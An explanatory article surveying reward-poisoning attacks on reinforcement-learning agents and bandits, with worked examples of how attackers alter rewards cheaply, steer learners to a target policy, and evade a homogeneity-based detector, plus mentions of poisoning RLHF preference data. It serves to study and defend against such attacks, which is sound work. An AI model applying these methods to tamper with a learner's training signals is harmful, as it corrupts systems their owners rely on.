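# Reward-poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning agents and their relation to bandit attacks

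## Reward poisoning, Markov decision processes and bandits

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent or learner, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards later. In a reward-poisoning attack, somebody changes the rewards during training so that the agent learns something its owner did not intend. The attacker usually wants the agent to learn a particular behaviour, called the target policy, and researchers study when this is possible, how to do it and how much tampering it takes. The answers are clearest for bandits, a simpler kind of reinforcement learning in which actions have no lasting consequences. Much of the theory concerns how far those answers carry over to settings where actions do have lasting consequences.

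### States, actions and values

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

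Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, use a corridor of five states as their running example. A corridor of three states, A, B and G, is enough for the definitions. The agent can move left or right, but a wall to the left of A keeps it at A if it moves left there. Every move earns −0.1, except the move from B into the goal G, which earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent then starts again.

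The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. One can read γ, as Murphy does in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

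Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

With γ = 0.9, the best policy in the corridor is to move right everywhere. It returns 1 from B and −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 from A. An agent at A that moves left into the wall once and then goes right gets −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. Right therefore beats left at A by 0.18, and because both moves earn the same immediate reward of −0.1, the whole difference comes from later rewards.

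Suppose an attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall, as the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper does at the left-most state. Bumping forever returns −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. If the attacker lowers the reward for going right at A, the cut has to exceed 1.8, because 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. The attacker could instead raise the reward for each bump by slightly more than 0.18, since 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8. Each raise is about a tenth the size of the cut, but the total change to the rewards is much larger, because the attacker has to raise the reward at every bump, whereas the cut applies only when the agent goes right at A.

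Many theoretical papers use an episodic MDP, which restarts after a fixed number of steps H. The fixed length makes discounting unnecessary. If H = 3 and the agent starts at A, going right twice gives a return of 0.9, and bumping three times gives −0.3.

### Bandits and regret

*A Bandit Framework for Optimal Selection of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a bandit as a Markov decision process with a single state, in which actions cannot change the environment and rewards are random. The actions are called arms, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In the basic version that Slivkins sets out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), there are K arms and T rounds. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward for that arm alone, drawn from the arm's fixed but unknown distribution. His first example is a news site that picks a headline for each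 visitor and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The site never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on another headline, so it has to explore by trying different headlines on some visitors.

A contextual bandit adds a state that the learner sees before it chooses. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the state is the page the user is viewing and the action is the choice of advertisement. A contextual bandit differs from a full MDP because the choice affects the reward but not the next state.

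Treat state A of the corridor as a bandit on its own and both arms pay −0.1. Lowering the reward for right by any amount at all, however small, then makes left the best arm. In the corridor the same swap took a cut of 1.8, because the attacker had to outweigh everything that the move leads to. (A later construction narrows the distance by treating a whole policy as one choice in a combinatorial bandit.)

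The usual yardstick for a learner is regret, the reward it loses by comparison with always playing the best arm. If μ(a) is the mean reward of arm a, and μ_best is the highest of these means, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T · μ_best − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, a thousand pulls of the worse arm add 200 to the regret. In an episodic MDP, regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent followed, summed over the episodes.

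A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, written o(T). Despite the name, its total regret may keep growing forever, as long as the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Slivkins proves such a bound for Successive Elimination, an algorithm that drops an arm once the data show it to be clearly worse than another. Its expected regret is at most of order √(KT log T) for any set of arms. When the gaps between the arms stay fixed, its regret is at most of order log T, multiplied by a constant that grows as the gaps shrink. Both bounds grow much more slowly than T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14.

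If an arm's mean lies Δ below the best one, each pull of it adds Δ to the regret, so the number of such pulls is at most R(T)/Δ, which is also o(T). In the long run, a no-regret learner therefore almost always plays the arm that is best according to the rewards it receives. An attacker who controls those rewards can exploit this guarantee by making a chosen arm appear best.

### The attack loop

One round of the attack runs as follows in the version of Zhang and colleagues.

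1. The agent, in state sₜ, takes action aₜ.
2. The environment produces a reward rₜ and moves the agent to the next state sₜ₊₁.
3. The attacker changes the reward to rₜ + δₜ.
4. The agent updates its estimates or its policy with the changed reward.

The attacker changes only the reward, leaving the state, action and transition intact. An agent that goes right from A still arrives at B, but the reward it observes is false.

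Their learner uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + δₜ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry. With a small probability ε it takes a random one, so that it keeps exploring.

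Suppose the table starts at zero, α = 0.5, and the agent goes right from A. Without an attack, the entry for right becomes 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. If the attacker subtracts 2 from the reward, it becomes 0.5 × (−2.1) = −1.05. The entry for left is still 0, so the agent turns toward the wall. If the attacker subtracts 2 every time the agent goes right at A, and the agent continues to explore, the estimates at A settle at −1 for left and −1.2 for right. The learning algorithm has worked correctly and found the best policy for the reward function the attacker created.

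The bandit version uses the same loop without the states. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) place the attacker between the environment and the algorithm, where it sees the chosen arm and its true reward before the algorithm receives any reward.

### What the attacker knows, and when

Papers on reward poisoning differ considerably in what they assume the attacker knows. In the white-box attack of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm and can read the agent's Q-table at every step; only future randomness is hidden. Such an attacker can mount an adaptive attack, in which δₜ depends on the learner's current estimates. The corridor attack above, which subtracts a fixed 2, is non-adaptive because it depends only on the state and action.

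The black-box attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is at the other extreme. It starts with no knowledge of the rewards, the transitions or the learners, beyond general guarantees that the learners do learn. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) describes a similar "tapping" attacker, which knows only the observations so far.

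The labels "white-box" and "black-box" do not fit every attack neatly. The attacker of Jun and colleagues does not know the arms' mean rewards and has to estimate them from the rewards it observes, which suggests a black-box attack. Yet each of their two attacks exploits the selection rule of one particular algorithm. "White-box" may mean that the attacker knows the environment, the learner, or both, so a paper's description of the attacker is a safer guide than its label.

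Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the rewards. In the batch setting, the training data already exist, and the attacker edits the stored rewards before the learner sees them. Zhang and colleagues call this the easier problem because the attacker can see all the data at once. In the online setting, the attacker must choose each δₜ during training, without knowing what the agent will do next. Some attacks fall in between. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method in which the attacker decides on the changes only after a batch of training steps, and lists this among the method's limitations.

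### Measuring the cost

Suppose the agent in the corridor goes right at A twenty times during training, and the attacker subtracts 2 from the reward each time. The largest single change is 2, the number of changes is 20, and their total size is 40. A limit on each of these quantities defines a different attack problem.

Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each change δₜ to a fixed Δ. This cap can make a target unreachable however long the attacker continues. If the attacker in the corridor may alter only the reward for going right at A, and by at most 1, then going right still returns −0.2, compared with −1 for the wall, and the attack never works. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead measure the total size of the changes, summing the absolute difference between true and changed reward over all steps and episodes. Counting the number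 of changes suits rewards that are only 0 or 1, such as clicks, because every change then has size 1 and the count equals the total size.

Papers also mix these measures. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tries to keep the changes small both per step and over the whole of training, whereas earlier work minimised the change per training batch. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* defines the attacker's cost as the size of each change plus a fixed penalty for every step on which a learner departs from the target policy. Zhang and colleagues cap each single change and use "cost" to mean the expected number of rounds in which the agent's Q-table does not yet favour the target. Their cost measures time, so it cannot be compared with a total of altered reward.

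An attack on a no-regret learner is usually considered efficient if its total attack cost grows more slowly than T. A cost proportional to T is easy to achieve, because an attacker who can rewrite every reward indefinitely can give the learner any reward function at a steady cost per round. With a total cost of o(T), the average cost per round falls towards zero while the learner still follows the target almost all the time.

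Whether an attacker can meet this standard depends on which rewards he changes. Suppose the two arms have means 0.6 and 0.4 and the target is the worse one. Raising its reward by 0.3 makes it the best arm, but if the attack succeeds, the learner pulls that arm in nearly every round, and over a million rounds the changes total almost 300,000. Lowering the other arm's reward by 0.3 also reverses the order, and the attacker has to do it only when the learner pulls that arm. If this happens 1,500 times, the changes total 450. Jun and colleagues make the general point that raising the target's reward requires a total change linear in T, whereas lowering the other arms' rewards requires one of order log T against a learner with logarithmic regret. The same holds in the corridor, where the attacker must add the bonus of 0.18 at every bump but make the cut of 1.8 only when the agent goes right, which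 happens increasingly rarely.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues formalize the standard by calling an environment attackable with respect to a target policy if, for any no-regret learner, some attack with total cost o(T) makes the learner follow the target in all but o(T) episodes, with high probability once T is large. If no such attack exists, the environment is intrinsically robust against that target, so attacks with o(T) cost fail even though the learner runs a standard algorithm without protection.

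The definition restricts only how the total grows with T, so the constants may be large, and an o(T) total does not bound any single change. For example, a simple range check would catch a reward of −2.1 in a corridor where unpoisoned rewards run from −0.1 to 1.

### Where an attacker could reach the rewards

Many systems take their rewards from people, which makes the rewards easier to poison than those computed by a physical sensor inside a locked laboratory. Zhang and colleagues mention recommender systems that learn from clicks, purchases and the time users spend on an item, and chatbots that learn from the sentiment of a user's reply, where a hostile user can answer a friendly remark with feigned anger. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add rewards that developers derive from human feedback, such as the preference data used to train language models, and training on a simulator that the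 developer has no reason to trust. An attacker could also alter rewards as they move through a system. Jun and colleagues describe large click systems that select an article, collect the click and update the policy in different places, which would let an attacker change the reward where the system joins it to the article or passes it on.

There is less evidence that anyone has done this. Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay is a good example of strangers steering a system that learns in public, but the users did this by feeding it remarks, not by computing a change δₜ to its reward. The attacker in the formal model is also stronger than a crowd of hostile users, because he sees and can change every reward, whereas a fake account controls only the feedback on its own visits.

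An attacker can alter more than the rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks that replace the agent's action before it takes effect and attacks that change the transitions. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, reports that most attacks on deep reinforcement learning target the state and relatively few target rewards or actions. Altering observations at test time gives a trained policy false information about its state without changing the policy, whereas reward poisoning changes the policy itself. Reward tampering by the agent requires no outside attacker, because the agent's own actions corrupt the reward signal.

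## Attacks on multi-armed bandits at logarithmic cost

Jun and colleagues measure an attack's cost by the total size of its changes to the rewards. Lowering the rewards of the other arms keeps this cost low because the attacker changes a reward only when the learner pulls one of those arms. Jun and colleagues first work out the cost for an attacker who knows every arm's mean reward.

Let the gap Δ be the amount by which another arm's mean reward exceeds the target's. Each time the learner pulls the other arm, the attacker subtracts Δ + m from the reward, for some margin m > 0. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm and the other arm's mean is m lower. A learner whose regret on this problem is at most C log T therefore pulls the other arm at most (C/m) log T times. The attacker changes the reward by Δ + m on each of these pulls, so the total change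 is of order log T. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack.

A cruder attacker subtracts the same constant from every non-target reward. This works exactly when the constant exceeds the largest gap. If it is too small, some other arm still looks best, so the learner settles on that arm and the attacker keeps altering rewards in nearly every round without steering the learner to the target.

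### A two-arm example

Suppose the target arm has mean reward 0.3, the other arm has mean reward 0.8, and the learner plays T = 1,000,000 rounds using UCB1, a version of the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms with few pulls, and picks the arm with the highest sum. For rewards within a range of width 1, the standard bound on the expected number of pulls of a worse arm is about 8 ln T / gap², plus a small constant, where ln T is about 13.8 and the gap is the difference between that arm's mean and the best arm's.

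If the attacker lowers the other arm by 0.6, its apparent mean is 0.2 and the apparent gap is 0.1. The bound gives about 11,050 pulls, for a total change of about 6,600. If he lowers it by 0.8, the apparent gap is 0.3, and the bound gives about 1,230 pulls and a total change of about 980. Each change is a third larger, but the total is 85 percent smaller because the number of pulls falls with the square of the apparent gap. The learner loses about 499,000 in true reward.

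A larger margin eventually stops reducing the total change to the rewards, because the learner has to try each arm at least once. With that one pull added to the bound, the total is smallest, at about 22, when the margin is about 11. Jun and colleagues find that the best margin grows like √(log T), and that with K arms the total is then of order K√(log T). A single change of more than 11 is unrealistic when unaltered rewards lie between 0 and 1.

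### Attackers who do not know the means

A real attacker would rarely know the means, so Jun and colleagues replace them with the averages seen so far and a bound on how wrong those averages can be. They assume that the attacker knows the learner's algorithm and the noise level σ, meaning that rewards scatter around their mean no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average of N unaltered rewards, for every arm and at every moment, then lies within

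β(N) = √[(2σ²/N) · ln(π²KN² / 3δ)]

of the true mean. For two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.31 after one pull, 0.05 after a hundred and 0.007 after ten thousand.

Their first attack is on epsilon-greedy, which picks a random arm with a small probability and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to keep that arm's average, as the learner sees it, at or below a ceiling:

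ceiling = (target's average) − 2β(number of target pulls).

Suppose the target has averaged 0.3 over 100 pulls, so the ceiling is 0.194. The other arm has had three pulls, with altered rewards totaling 0.57, and its fourth pull gives a reward of 0.8. Four pulls averaging 0.194 would total 0.776, so the attacker subtracts 0.57 + 0.8 − 0.776 = 0.594 from the fourth reward.

The allowance is 2β because the target's observed average may be β above its true mean now and β below it later. This margin keeps the target's average the highest, so the learner picks the target whenever it is not exploring. The attacker cannot prevent random exploration but does not need to know its schedule. If the exploration probability falls like 1/t, each non-target arm gets on the order of log T pulls, and the attack cost is about the sum of the gaps times log T, plus a noise term of order σK√(log T). In a simulation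 with a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

Bigger changes to the rewards do not lower the cost of attacking epsilon-greedy, because it explores on a fixed schedule and so explores a terrible arm as often as a slightly inferior one. UCB, by contrast, returns to an arm only when the arm's bonus makes up for its low average. In round t, the version that Jun and colleagues attack gives an arm with N pulls a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / N). The attacker uses the same ceiling as before, lowered by a margin m. UCB can then pick a non-target arm again only if that arm's bonus is at least m, which requires N ≤ 9σ² ln t / m². Their theorem bounds the pulls of each non-target arm by 2 + 9σ² ln T / m². The cost is at most this bound times (Δ + m), summed over the non-target arms, plus a noise term.

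With the same two arms, σ = 0.1 and, for simplicity, each reward equal to its arm's mean, UCB tries each arm once without interference and pulls the better arm in round 3. With m = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.3 − 0.62 − 0.2 = −0.52. The arm's first reward was 0.8, so the second has to be about −1.85, and the attacker subtracts 2.65. The bonus of an arm with two pulls grows so slowly that UCB does not pull it again for more than three million rounds, so an attack lasting a million rounds needs only that one change. The totals above were larger partly because UCB1 allows for much noisier rewards. The simulations of Jun and colleagues show a similar pattern, with a large change near the start and slow growth in the total afterwards. In one simulation, the learner pulled the target arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 times without the attack.

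### The cheapest possible attack

An attacker who knows T can choose m accordingly and reduce the cost against UCB to order Kσ√(log T), apart from log log factors. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know T can do as well. Zuo (2020) showed in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* that such an attacker can, by using a margin of 3σ × 1.1ⁿ after the nth pull of a non-target arm. Because the margin grows with each pull, the number of pulls grows only like log log T. In a million rounds, the formula allows at most 14 pulls of each non-target arm.

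*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024) also proves matching lower bounds on the attack cost for UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, so no attack can do much better. After a single pull, an arm's UCB bonus in round T is 3σ√(log T), and the attacker has to lower the arm's average enough to cancel it. Any successful attack on UCB therefore has a cost at least on the order of Δ + σ√(log T). Against epsilon-greedy, the minimum is of order Δ log T, because the attacker has to offset the gap Δ at every exploratory pull. Over a long run, UCB therefore has a lower attack cost than epsilon-greedy, even though it is the more sophisticated algorithm. Thompson sampling, the third algorithm covered by the bounds, draws a random value for each arm's mean from its current probability distribution and picks the arm with the highest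 value.

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) measures an attack by the number of rewards altered rather than the total size of the changes, and proves that a successful attack must alter on the order of log T rewards. This bound can hold only if the size of each change is limited, since Zuo's attacker succeeds with far fewer alterations by making them very large.

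### Attackers who do not know the algorithm

The two attacks of Jun and colleagues depend on the learner's selection rule. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed that requirement with an attack called ACE, for adaptive attack by constant estimation. The attacker keeps his own record of the unaltered rewards. When the learner pulls a non-target arm a, he subtracts

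(average of a) − (average of the target) + β(pulls of a) + β(pulls of the target),

or nothing if this is negative. The expression is an upper confidence bound on the gap, so with high probability it is at least as large as the true gap. In the example it starts at 0.5 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 1.12 after one pull of each arm. After 100 pulls of the other arm and 10,000 of the target, it has fallen to 0.56.

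Liu and Shroff prove that ACE works against any learner with logarithmic regret. The total attack cost is of order log T times the sum, over the non-target arms, of Δ + 4β(1). The cost is higher, though, when the attacker does not know the algorithm. In their simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, ACE had a slightly higher cost than the specialised attack on epsilon-greedy and a much higher cost than the one on UCB.

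They conclude that no good bandit algorithm can withstand such an attack. Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023) likewise report in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* that attackers can manipulate no-regret learners with small total changes to the rewards on every ordinary bandit instance, but not on every linear bandit, where the arms' rewards depend on shared parameters. Some algorithms tolerate corrupted rewards, but they assume a weaker attacker who must fix the changes before seeing which arm the learner chooses.

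The conclusion is a little too strong. Regret guarantees for stochastic bandits assume that each arm's reward distribution stays fixed, but under ACE the altered rewards drift upwards as β shrinks. A learner could therefore treat such drift as a sign of tampering and still keep its guarantee in normal operation.

### Detecting the changes

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) turns this idea into a test of homogeneity, which checks whether all the rewards from one arm could come from a single distribution. After every pull, the learner computes an interval of ±β(N) around the arm's current average. Without an attack, all these intervals contain the arm's true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner raises an alarm if an arm's intervals no longer have a value in common.

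The one-change attack on UCB fails this test immediately. The better arm's interval runs from 0.49 to 1.11 after its first pull and from −0.78 to −0.27 after the second, altered pull, so the two intervals do not overlap. Wang and colleagues prove that any attack that reliably succeeds against UCB or epsilon-greedy, including ACE and the attacks of Jun and colleagues, risks detection, and that the risk is high when the first arm pulled is much better than the target. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected the attack of Jun and colleagues on UCB with high probability.

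However, the test detects change over time, so low rewards alone do not trigger it. If the attacker subtracts the same amount from every reward of an arm, from the first pull on, the arm is statistically identical to one with a lower mean. An attacker who knows the means can therefore run the oracle attack from the first pull and trigger the test no more often than unpoisoned data would.

An attacker who does not know the means cannot tell how much to subtract from the learner's first reward, because he has no other reward to compare it with. The value the learner records for it also limits what he can do to that arm later. The stealthy attack of Wang and colleagues leaves this first reward, r, unchanged. For each other non-target arm, it picks a shift that puts the arm's first reward well below r, and applies the same shift to all of that arm's later rewards. It lowers the first arm's average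 only as far as the test permits, towards r − β(1).

This is enough if r − β(1) lies below the target's mean, and the stealthy attack then succeeds with high probability against UCB and epsilon-greedy at logarithmic cost. If r − β(1) lies above that mean, then with high probability any attack on these two algorithms either sets off the alarm or fails. In the two-arm example with σ = 0.1, if the learner pulls the better arm first, the attack needs r to be below 0.61. When r is normally distributed around 0.8, this happens about 3 percent of the time.

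The test protects the learner well in this example, but Wang and colleagues construct other low-regret algorithms against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds. They also leave open what the learner should do after an alarm, and in their experiments they stopped counting target pulls at that point. The protection also weakens as noise grows, because β(1) is proportional to σ. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ can be as large as 1/2, and a learner that allows for this has a β(1) of about 1.6 with two arms. That exceeds the range of the rewards, so the condition for the stealthy attack always holds.

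### Rewards with a fixed range

Jun and colleagues assumed that the attacker could subtract any amount from a reward. If the rewards are clicks, recorded as 0 or 1, the attacker cannot change one by 2.65 or produce the negative average that the attack on UCB requires. They noted that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis.

The cheaper of the two attacks on UCB1 in the example nevertheless works with clicks. Lowering a mean of 0.8 by 0.8 amounts to turning every click on the other arm into a non-click. The attacker alters about 980 of the roughly 1,230 rewards. He does not need to know the means, every altered reward is valid, and the homogeneity test sees an arm that has paid 0 from the beginning. (A human operator might still wonder why nobody ever clicks on it.)

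This attack relies on the target's mean being well above 0, because the apparent gap can never exceed that mean. The bound rises to about 123,000 pulls with a mean of 0.03, and to more than a million with a mean of 0.01, which is too large to guarantee anything.

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) also object that no attacker can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. Their attacker can only add fake records, such as reviews from invented accounts, with ratings inside the valid range. Against UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has pulled a non-target arm on the order of log T times, then adds a batch of the lowest possible ratings. The arm's average drops below the target's, and with high probability UCB does not return to it before round T. The number of fake records grows more slowly than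 T, but the proof requires the lowest rating to be clearly below the target's mean.

All these attacks lower the other arms' rewards, whereas people who buy fake reviews usually want praise for their own product. Raising the target's rewards makes more sense when the attacker tampers with stored data before the learner uses it. Liu and Shroff treat this offline problem as a quadratic program, which finds the smallest sum of squared changes that makes the learner pick the target next. Suppose a log holds 900 pulls of the better arm and 100 of the target, with averages 0.5 apart. To make the averages equal, the program lowers each reward of the better arm by 0.05 and raises each reward of the target by 0.45, because the target has fewer entries to change. In their simulations with five arms and 1,000 stored rounds, the root of the sum of squared changes was less than 10 percent of the same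 measure for the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 2 percent for UCB and 5 percent for Thompson sampling.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker sometimes has to add favourable records for the target arm as well as unfavourable records for the others. The attacker adds fake but valid records before a UCB learner goes live and cannot intervene afterwards. If the target's mean is well above the lowest possible reward, on the order of K log T records are enough. If the mean is at or very near the lowest reward, unfavourable records cannot push the other arms below the target, so the attacker has to raise the target's average by some amount z. Genuine rewards dilute the favourable records over T rounds, so the attacker needs on the order of zT of them. The attack also needs about (log T)/z² unfavourable records for each other arm, to shrink its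 exploration bonus below z. Choosing z to minimise the total gives on the order of T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3) records, and no attack that keeps UCB on the target in every round can improve on this order.

For two arms, a million rounds, rewards between 0 and 1 and σ = 1/2, the leading term is about 59,000 fake records, two thirds of which report high rewards for the target arm. The number of fake records still grows more slowly than T, but no longer logarithmically.

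## The smallest change to a reward table that makes a chosen policy optimal

Liu and Shroff's quadratic program finds the smallest change to a bandit's stored rewards that makes a chosen arm look best. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) solves the same problem for Markov decision processes, where changing one reward also changes the value of every state from which the agent can reach that reward.

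The victim learns from a fixed log of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting and each reward R(s, a) by averaging the logged rewards for that state and action, then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker sees the whole log, knows how the victim makes its estimates, and may change any logged reward to any number.

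### The attacker's program

The attacker wants new rewards r as close as possible to the logged rewards r⁰, under which the target policy π† beats every alternative by a margin ε > 0:

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to, for every state s and action a,

R(s, a) = average of the new rewards logged for (s, a),

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)),

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε whenever a is not the target action.

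The equation for Q is the Bellman equation. For an optimal policy, it normally contains a maximum over the next actions, which would make the constraint nonlinear. The attacker can replace this maximum with the Q value of the target action, because the last line guarantees that the two are equal. All the constraints are then linear in the unknowns.

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, and the attacker can choose which norm to use. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the 2-norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute change. The program is convex with any of these, so every local minimum is global and a standard solver finds the smallest change. Measuring size by the number of altered rewards would make the program non-convex, but minimising the 1-norm tends to leave most rewards unchanged.

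Ma and colleagues prove that the program has a solution for every target policy. The attacker can choose a Q-table with ε for each target action and 0 for everything else, then use the Bellman equation to compute the rewards that produce it. These are (1 − γ)ε for the target actions and −γε for the others. The choice of target therefore affects only how much the rewards must change.

### Stay or leave

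Suppose an agent has two actions in its starting state. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in the same state. "Leave" gives a reward of 0 and takes it to an end state where every reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 for staying for ever and 0 for leaving. The attacker wants to make leaving optimal by a margin of 0.1.

Lowering the reward for staying by 1.1 is enough to make leaving optimal, because an agent that stays once and then leaves gets −0.1, while an agent that leaves immediately gets 0.

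Raising the reward for leaving takes 11, ten times as much. An agent that stays once can still leave on the next step and collect the higher reward then, so nine tenths of any raise also benefits staying. A raise of x makes leaving worth x and staying worth 1 + 0.9x, and the difference reaches 0.1 only at x = 11. With γ = 0, as in a bandit, the later reward counts for nothing, and either change is 1.1. (In the corridor, the raise was a tenth of the cut, because the agent collected it at every bump. Here the agent leaves only once.)

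The attacker can also spread the change over all three rewards. If S, L and E are the rewards for staying, for leaving and for each step in the end state, the whole program reduces to one condition:

(1 − γ)L + γE − S ≥ 0.1.

The original rewards put the left side at −1, so the attacker has to add 1.1 to it. The best way to do this depends on how he measures size:

| Measure | Change to stay | Change to leave | Change to end state | Size |
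|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes (1-norm) | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Root of sum of squares (2-norm) | −0.604 | +0.060 | +0.544 | 0.815 |
| Largest change (∞-norm) | −0.55 | +0.55 | +0.55 | 0.55 |

The three coefficients, 1 − γ, γ and 1, add up to 2 for any discount factor, so changing each reward by at most 0.55 is enough, as it is in the bandit. Discounting increases the required change only if the attacker alters the reward for leaving and no other.

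In a log, each state and action may appear many times. Ma and colleagues show that the attacker can shift all the rewards for the same state and action by the same amount without increasing the total change needed, so that total depends on how many such records there are. Suppose the log holds 100 records of staying, 10 of leaving and 10 of the end state. Lowering every reward for staying by 1.1 adds up to 110. Raising every end-state reward by 1.22 has the same effect on the learner and adds up to about 12. The total is smallest when the attacker alters records that are rare but have a large influence on the values.

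Before solving the program, the attacker can estimate how large the change must be. Let Δ be ε plus the largest amount, over all states, by which another action's value exceeds the target action's in the learner's original Q-table. The smallest possible value of the largest change then lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. In the example, Δ is 10.1, so the range is 0.505 to about 9.6, and the true answer is 0.55. The bounds are equal when γ = 0, but the upper bound is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower. That ratio is 19 here and grows without limit as γ approaches 1, which makes the bounds a poor guide to the required change for agents that weight future rewards heavily.

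### Grids and a vehicle

The first experiment of Ma and colleagues uses two states and a log of four records. Staying in either state earns a reward of 1, and moving to the other earns 0. The smallest attack in the 2-norm that makes the learner always move, by a margin of 1, swaps these rewards. It changes all four by 1, so it has size 2. Ma and colleagues compare this attack with reward shaping, which alters rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Shaping lowers all four rewards by 1 and so also has size 2, but the learner still stays. Changes of the same size can therefore have different effects on the learned policy.

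Their second experiment is a grid with walls. Entering most cells gives a reward of -1, entering some gives -10, and the goal gives 2. The attacker wants the agent to take a shorter route that crosses two of the -10 cells. In the 2-norm, the attack has size 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. When the attacker minimises the 1-norm instead, the only change is to raise the reward for one action at the goal by 3.27. The agent stays at the goal after arriving, so it collects this increase at every later step, which is worth about 33 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Arriving sooner is then worth the two penalties of 10. The rewards along the route are unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

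In a second grid, the agent can reach a nearby goal worth 1 or a distant one worth 2, and the attacker sends it to the distant one. The change to the rewards has a 2-norm of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. The 1-norm version of the attack alters 12 of 124 rewards.

The second kind of victim is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and control, plus noise, and the loss is quadratic. Its best policy is always a linear rule, control = K × state + k. The attacker can therefore target only linear rules that are optimal for some quadratic loss. The exact attack problem is hard because the learner fits its loss function under its own constraints. Ma and colleagues replace it with a stricter, convex problem, which yields an attack that works but may be larger than necessary.

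They tested this on a simulated vehicle, using a log of 400 steps under random control. A learner trained on the original log drives the vehicle to the point (0, 0), and the attacker wants it to stop near (0, 1). After the attack, the learner's K is almost the same as before, but k contains a constant push of 1.35 in the second direction. The reward changes have a 2-norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. An attacker who minimises the 1-norm of the changes instead alters only 10 of the 400 rewards.

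These comparisons with the original rewards make the attack look somewhat smaller than it is. Adding 100 to every reward would not change the best policy or the smallest successful attack, but it would make that attack look far smaller relative to the original rewards. The share of rewards altered would stay the same.

### Deviations in a single state

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) score whole policies by their average reward per step over an endless run, and require the target policy's score to exceed every other policy's by ε. Written out directly, this requirement takes one constraint for each other policy, and an environment with 18 states and four actions has about 69 billion policies.

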